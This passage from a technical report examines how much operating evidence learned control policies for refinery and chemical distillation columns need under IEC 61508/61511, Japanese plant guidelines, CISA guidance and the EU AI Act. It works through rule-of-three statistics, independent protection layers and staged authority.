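The list is also skewed toward successes, because vendors and their customers announce projects that worked and have little reason to publicize a disappointing policy they switched off after three months. Researchers did publish a full account of a real test at the heating network in Darmstadt, and there the policy cost slightly more to run than the rules it was meant to improve on.

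Imubit's customers are probably in the best position to make the missing comparison between learned controllers and MPC. A refinery that still has its old MPC could alternate the two controllers weekly on the same unit, with the same limits and prices, and publish the difference in results.

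## Safety standards and the amount of operating evidence needed

A side-by-side trial at a refinery would show which controller is more profitable, but not how often a learned policy fails dangerously, because such failures should be too rare to appear in a few months of operation. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how process plants deal with such failures. IEC 61508 covers electrical and computer-based safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in process plants.

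### What a safety system has to achieve

Both standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. The higher the level, the less often the safety system may fail.

| SIL | Chance that a trip fails when the plant needs it | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that acts continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
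| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers work out the required safety integrity level (SIL) from the hazard. For example, if a column loses its cooling water once in ten years, and the company will accept a dangerous overpressure from this cause once in 5,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires SIL 2.

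Failure rates suit hardware, because engineers can measure how often valves and sensors wear out or stick. Software errors are design errors, present from the first day. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development techniques for each SIL instead of a failure probability, according to the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. Those techniques suit a trained network poorly, because its individual weights, unlike lines of code, have no written specification to be checked against.

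### The limit on claims for ordinary control

MPC and learned policies that move setpoints belong to the ordinary control system, which needs no SIL. IEC 61511 mainly limits how much credit the owner may give that system in a safety calculation. Clause 8.2.2, which the engineering consultancy Kenexis calls probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard, bars the owner from assuming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour. HSE applies the same limit. An owner who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller, and has to build and maintain it as one.

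Clause 9.3 limits how much risk reduction the owner can claim for a control system that prevents an accident started by something else. According to Kenexis, the owner may assume that the control system reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten, and may count it no more than twice in one accident scenario. A standby computer that takes over when the main one fails does not count as redundancy. This matters for learned policies because a standby running the same network would take the same wrong action.

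These two clauses do not rule out a neural network for ordinary control, but the owner must still justify assuming a rate as low as 10⁻⁵. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* lists three acceptable justifications: operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis, or data from industry databases. Owners can find such data for DCS hardware, but little of any of the three exists for a learned policy on a distillation column.

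### What newer standards allow for AI

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI. On the column, a network could decide when to trip the steam, a conventional trip could protect the column while a network controls it, or engineers could use AI to help design a conventional trip. ENEOS Materials and Aramco both use the second arrangement, with conventional protection around a learned controller.

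According to TR 5469, an AI model can meet functional safety requirements if it rests on a known scientific relationship and is transparent and sufficiently complete. It is much easier to argue that a short table of gains meets these conditions than that a large network does. The report also covers supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements.

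Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will set requirements, Part 2 will give guidance, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a company that wants a network to perform a trip has no settled international standard to follow.

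### Japan's guidelines for plants

The Japanese guidelines are more specific. The ministries wrote them because plant owners had no accepted way to assess the reliability of AI. One owner told them that his company used AI only for non-critical equipment, and that such equipment might not need inspecting at all. Experience with that equipment provides little evidence of how reliable AI would be on critical equipment.

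Under the guidelines, machine learning may not perform a safety function at SIL 2 or above. For other uses, the assurance required depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and who checks it. Assurance levels run from 0 to 1, and a higher level requires more thorough data, testing and records.

| Worst result of a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person or another system confirms it first | Output only informs a person's decision |
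|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of 100 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Other injuries needing treatment, or damage of 10 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | Level 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller damage | SIL assessment | Level 0.2 | Level 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

If a bad setpoint on the column could cause a few million yen of damage, a policy that only informs the operator needs level 0.1, but a policy that acts directly requires the owner to carry out a SIL assessment of all the safety systems involved. If a separate trip of proven reliability prevents the damage, the column moves to the bottom row, where letting the policy act directly doesn't raise the level. A conventional program that restricts the policy's output can also lower the level by one step,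 for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The Liaison Council argues that plants should combine AI with existing protection rather than demand perfect accuracy from it.

The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) applies this to an RL controller from Yokogawa and JSR. Operators decided whether to use its recommendations, its output had to stay within the range the equipment could safely handle, and the developers tested it on a year of plant data. The example almost certainly describes the Yokkaichi column before the controller began operating it directly. The summary also covers a system from the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that acts directly on the plant, with interlocks and safety valves still in place. Its developers required it to report when the plant leaves the range covered in training. The system learned from records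 to predict the plant's future behavior, so it seems closer to MPC with a learned model than to a learned policy.

The guidelines require a separate assessment for every plant, even when two plants install the same trained component. Developers must also decide in advance when they will update the component and how they will test each update. For AI that has already run in the field, a draft method from Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, NITE (2022), relies on the error rate in field data. It also covers where the training data came from and how developers made up for rare events missing from it.

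### American guidance and European law

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises owners to check first whether an established technology already meets the need, which at many refineries would favor the existing MPC.

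An owner who decides to use AI should test it on dedicated equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then in the plant. The owner should also set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. CISA wants owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

A strict reading of that advice would rule out most closed-loop policies. A controller that acts once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. But CISA also describes using thresholds or changes of state to bring a person in, so an operator might approve only moves outside a normal range. The guidance focuses on machine learning and large language models, so a linear MPC with the same authority over the column falls outside that focus,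 although CISA says owners may apply the guidance to conventional automation too.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for industrial AI have not yet taken effect. It imposes extra obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include some used in critical infrastructure. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force postponed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation.

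The EU AI Act's high-risk entry for critical infrastructure, as adopted in 2024, covers only safety components of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A policy that moves setpoints in a refinery probably falls outside it, because refining isn't on the list and separate equipment performs the safety function. A network that decided when to shut down a gas supply system would probably be covered.

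The standards and laws are strict about AI in safety functions but leave owners much more freedom in ordinary control. None specifies how many hours a learned policy must run before an owner may trust it. In November 2024, ISO and IEC opened a ballot on a proposed specification for statistical assessment, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, but the basic statistics are simple enough to work out without it.

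### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P = e^(−λT)

If λT is large, a clean record is unlikely. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

Under the rule of three, T hours of operation without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

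| Time without a dangerous failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 10⁻⁵ an hour, or 0.088 a year |

The 840-hour test at Yokkaichi therefore did not rule out a dangerous failure every 12 days. Even after four years of operation, one every 16 months is still possible. The true rate may well be far lower, but the record is too short to show it. To support the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets an owner assume, one column would have to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure.

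At 70% confidence, which reliability engineers often use for safety hardware, the column needs about 14 years. After a single failure, the limit at 95% confidence becomes 4.7/T, so the column would need 54 years in total.

People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. ENEOS Materials reports no problems caused by the model, but a company could say this truthfully even if the rule-based limits had blocked several bad moves. The most useful definition is probably any event in which the controller's moves would have required a trip, a relief valve or an emergency action by an operator. Hours when the policy was switched off don't count as operating evidence, so if operators switch it off whenever the plant becomes difficult to control, the record doesn't show how the policy performs in those conditions.

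### Adding up hours from many plants

A vendor with 20 controllers could collect 300,000 operating hours in less than two years. The more than 100 controllers that Imubit reports would take about four months. A count of their trips and emergency overrides could provide more evidence than decades of operation at one plant, but no such count appears to be public.

However, a combined record describes only the average controller. Suppose 20 policies run for a year without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, their average failure rate is below 0.15 a year with 95% confidence. But even if one of them fails once a year on average and the other 19 never fail, there is a 37% chance that all 20 get through the year without a failure. The average would then badly mislead the owner of the failing policy about its risk.

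The Liaison Council's rule of assessing each plant separately makes sense because each network learned from a different simulator or set of records, and one poor simulator is enough to produce a bad policy. Records from many plants are better evidence about the parts the plants share, such as the program that clips the moves, the watchdog and the return to PID control. They also show how good the vendor's method is on average, which is useful to a new customer with no operating hours of its own.

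### When the count starts again

Once engineers retrain a policy, its earlier operating record no longer applies directly. If they retrain it every year, no version runs for more than a year, and they can never use the rule of three to show a failure rate below three a year. Yokogawa later reported that a new version took over at Yokkaichi in April 2022. If so, the 840-hour test was of a different controller from the one that has run since.

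Engineers can keep using part of the old version's operating record as evidence if they run the old and new versions on the same logged data. If the moves are nearly identical in 98% of the recorded situations, the old experience remains relevant there and testing can concentrate on the other 2%. This is a judgment rather than a proof, because small differences in the moves can gradually take the plant into conditions in which neither version has operated. A policy that keeps learning in service has the same problem continuously.

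Changes to the plant, such as the new level instrument at Toledo, can also restart the count for an unchanged policy.

### Conditions that never occurred

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but a controller may run perfectly in normal operation and fail every time the cooling water stops. If the water stops once every five years on average, there is a 45% chance that it never stops in four years of operation, so a clean record could easily include no test of the controller in that situation. Yet failing every time would add 0.2 failures a year, more than twice the rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour.

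For such conditions, it is better to count events than hours, and the rule of three still applies. After n successes and no failures, the chance of failure in each event is below about 3/n. To show that the policy fails in fewer than one in ten cooling-water losses, a plant would need to go through about 30 of them without a failure, which would take 150 years.

Nobody will wait that long, so this evidence has to come from simulated upsets. Engineers can run 300 in a night, and 300 successes would put the failure rate below 1%. But that estimate applies only to upsets like the simulated ones, and only if the simulator represents them properly. The 840-hour test had a milder version of the same problem, since it provided no evidence about summer.

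### Whether MPC ever met this standard

No single MPC is likely to have accumulated this much operating evidence. The one at the Ras Tanura refinery needed a new model after less than five years, and a new model restarts the count of operating time, just as retraining does for a learned policy. By 1980 Shell's engineers had four applications on catalytic crackers. Even if all four had run without interruption since the method was first used in 1973, their combined operating time would have been 28 years, less than the 34 needed.

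MPC as a whole has run for far more hours than are needed to test it against the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If the 4,600 applications that vendors reported in 1999 had all run continuously, they would have completed about 40 million hours in a year, and a failure rate at the limit would have produced about 400 dangerous failures. Nobody can tell from the accident record whether the real number was lower, because plant protection stops nearly all such failures from causing accidents. Showing that MPC met the limit on average would have required counting those failures across the industry, and no published count is known.

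Engineers once had the same doubts about computers in general. Brazendale (1995) warned that computer-based systems have a very large number of failure modes, some of them unpredictable, and cannot be fully tested. The number of MPC applications roughly doubled over the next four years.

Demanding 34 clean years from a learned policy in the same position would therefore be a double standard. Still, an hour of operation provides more evidence about a linear MPC than about a learned policy, because the MPC model's gains don't reverse between tested conditions, as a network's can, and its prediction errors usually give early warning. This advantage is smaller when many limits are active in untested combinations.

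Refineries accepted MPC without this kind of proof because they didn't have to rely on MPC for safety. The same argument can apply to learned policies.

### How independent protection reduces the hours

Suppose a failed controller drives the column towards overpressure. An accident happens only if the operator misses the alarm, the trip fails and the relief valve fails. If these failures are independent,

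accidents per year = controller failures per year × P(operator) × P(trip) × P(relief valve)

This example assumes that the operator fails one time in ten, as HSE typically assumes, that the trip fails one time in 100, which is the weak end of SIL 2, and that the relief valve fails 4% of the time, which is Foord's figure. It also assumes that the company accepts one accident of this kind in 10,000 years. The table shows how often the controller may fail and how much operation without failure the rule of three requires.

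| Protection that works independently | Controller failures allowed per year | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, trip and relief valve | 2.5 | 1.2 years |
| Trip and relief valve | 0.25 | 12 years |
| Operator and relief valve | 0.025 | 120 years |

Adding the trip reduces the evidence needed from 120 years to just over one. The first row is slightly too generous, because the SIL table's failure probabilities for trips assume no more than one demand a year. If the controller were the only cause of demands, the owner should therefore want at least three clean years. Yokkaichi has passed three years, though nobody outside the companies can check which protection the column has.

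This calculation depends heavily on the operator, who is its weakest part. At Toledo, an operator facing hundreds of alarms an hour was far less than 90% reliable. An owner who gives the operator no credit needs either 12 years of operating evidence or a SIL 3 trip, which brings the requirement back to its previous level. The calculation is also invalid if the controller and the trip share a sensor.

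Protection systems do not reduce the cost of a shutdown. If a reactor makes $50 million of product a year and every trip stops it for three days, each trip costs about $410,000 in sales. At 0.75 trips a year, the plant would lose about $310,000 annually, almost a third of the $1 million in extra sales from 2% more throughput. A refinery might reject such a policy for financial reasons long before safety became a problem.

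### How tight limits reduce the hours

In some cases, a limit on the moves can make the network's reliability irrelevant to safety. The example column follows

y(next) = 0.8y + 0.4u + d

Suppose the trip acts when the pressure drop y goes above 14, and the disturbance d never exceeds 1. If conventional software caps the feed u at 4.5, then even from y = 14 the next value is at most

0.8 × 14 + 0.4 × 4.5 + 1 = 14

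No sequence of feeds can take the column past the trip point. The owner now needs evidence that the cap works, that d stays below 1 and that the model is right, but doesn't need evidence about the network. If the feed's real effect were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the result would be 14.45 and the column would trip.

With d at zero, the column is most profitable at a feed of 5, so a cap of 4.5 cuts the feed by 10% every hour of the year. That loss would cancel the benefit of almost any controller. Tight limits cost less where the gain doesn't come from higher feed, as at Yokkaichi, where the policy saved steam by balancing two sources of heat. On a refinery column that is most profitable close to flooding, a cap tight enough to be safe by itself will usually cost too much, and the owner has to rely on the trip and on experience.

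### Stages of authority

A plant can start a policy with little authority and add more as evidence accumulates. The stages below combine CISA's order of testing with the statistics above. The numbers are reasonable starting points, but no standard requires them.

| What the policy may do | Evidence before it may do more |
|---|---|
| Run only on a simulator | 300 varied upsets without reaching a trip point, including wrong gains, failed sensors and missing MVs |
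| Calculate moves from live data without applying them | Simulator agrees with the plant; the cap, watchdog and return to PID control all work when engineers trigger them |
| Advise operators | Several months covering the main feeds; an explanation for every type of advice that operators reject |
| Move setpoints within a range where it cannot cause a trip | One year, including every season, with no emergency action and no more alarms than before |
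| Move setpoints within the range an MPC would have | Three years or more without a dangerous failure, depending on the protection |
| Stay on during upsets and start-ups | About 30 successes in each type of event, mostly on a simulator that has reproduced real ones |
| Perform a safety function | Compliance with a standard that accepts learned components at the required SIL |

A year in which operators mostly followed the policy's advice is good evidence that the policy is sensible in ordinary conditions. As at Yokkaichi, however, it provides little evidence about the moves they rejected.

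The year at reduced authority allows evidence to be collected while failures do little damage. It does not prove that dangerous failures are rare, since the limit is still three a year. Alarms are useful evidence because they are much more frequent than trips. Suppose the high alarm on the column's pressure drop sounded 24 times in the last year under the old controller and eight times in a year under the policy. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred times. That is good evidence that the policy handles ordinary disturbances better, although a rare failure may have a completely different cause.

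Engineers have to decide beforehand what happens after a failure. The simplest rule is to return the policy to the previous stage until they have found the cause, corrected it and repeated the tests. The network's weights should stay fixed within a stage, and engineers should first check that each new version makes nearly the same control moves as the old one. If it doesn't, it should go back to only recommending moves.

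ENEOS Materials moved faster than this. When it formally adopted its learned policy, after about a year of closed-loop operation, the upper limit on dangerous failures under the rule of three was still about three a year. The decision was reasonable if the interlocks could handle that many, and with the operating record since then, the limit has fallen to a quarter of that. A refinery with a working MPC has less reason to hurry because it would gain less from the change.

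A policy also does not have to advance through every stage. One that only moves setpoints in normal operation, and hands the column to PID loops and operators when an upset begins, has roughly the authority of most MPCs. Most of the remaining profit is available at that level. Evidence that a policy can run the column through upsets is far harder to collect, and a mistake during an upset is far more dangerous.
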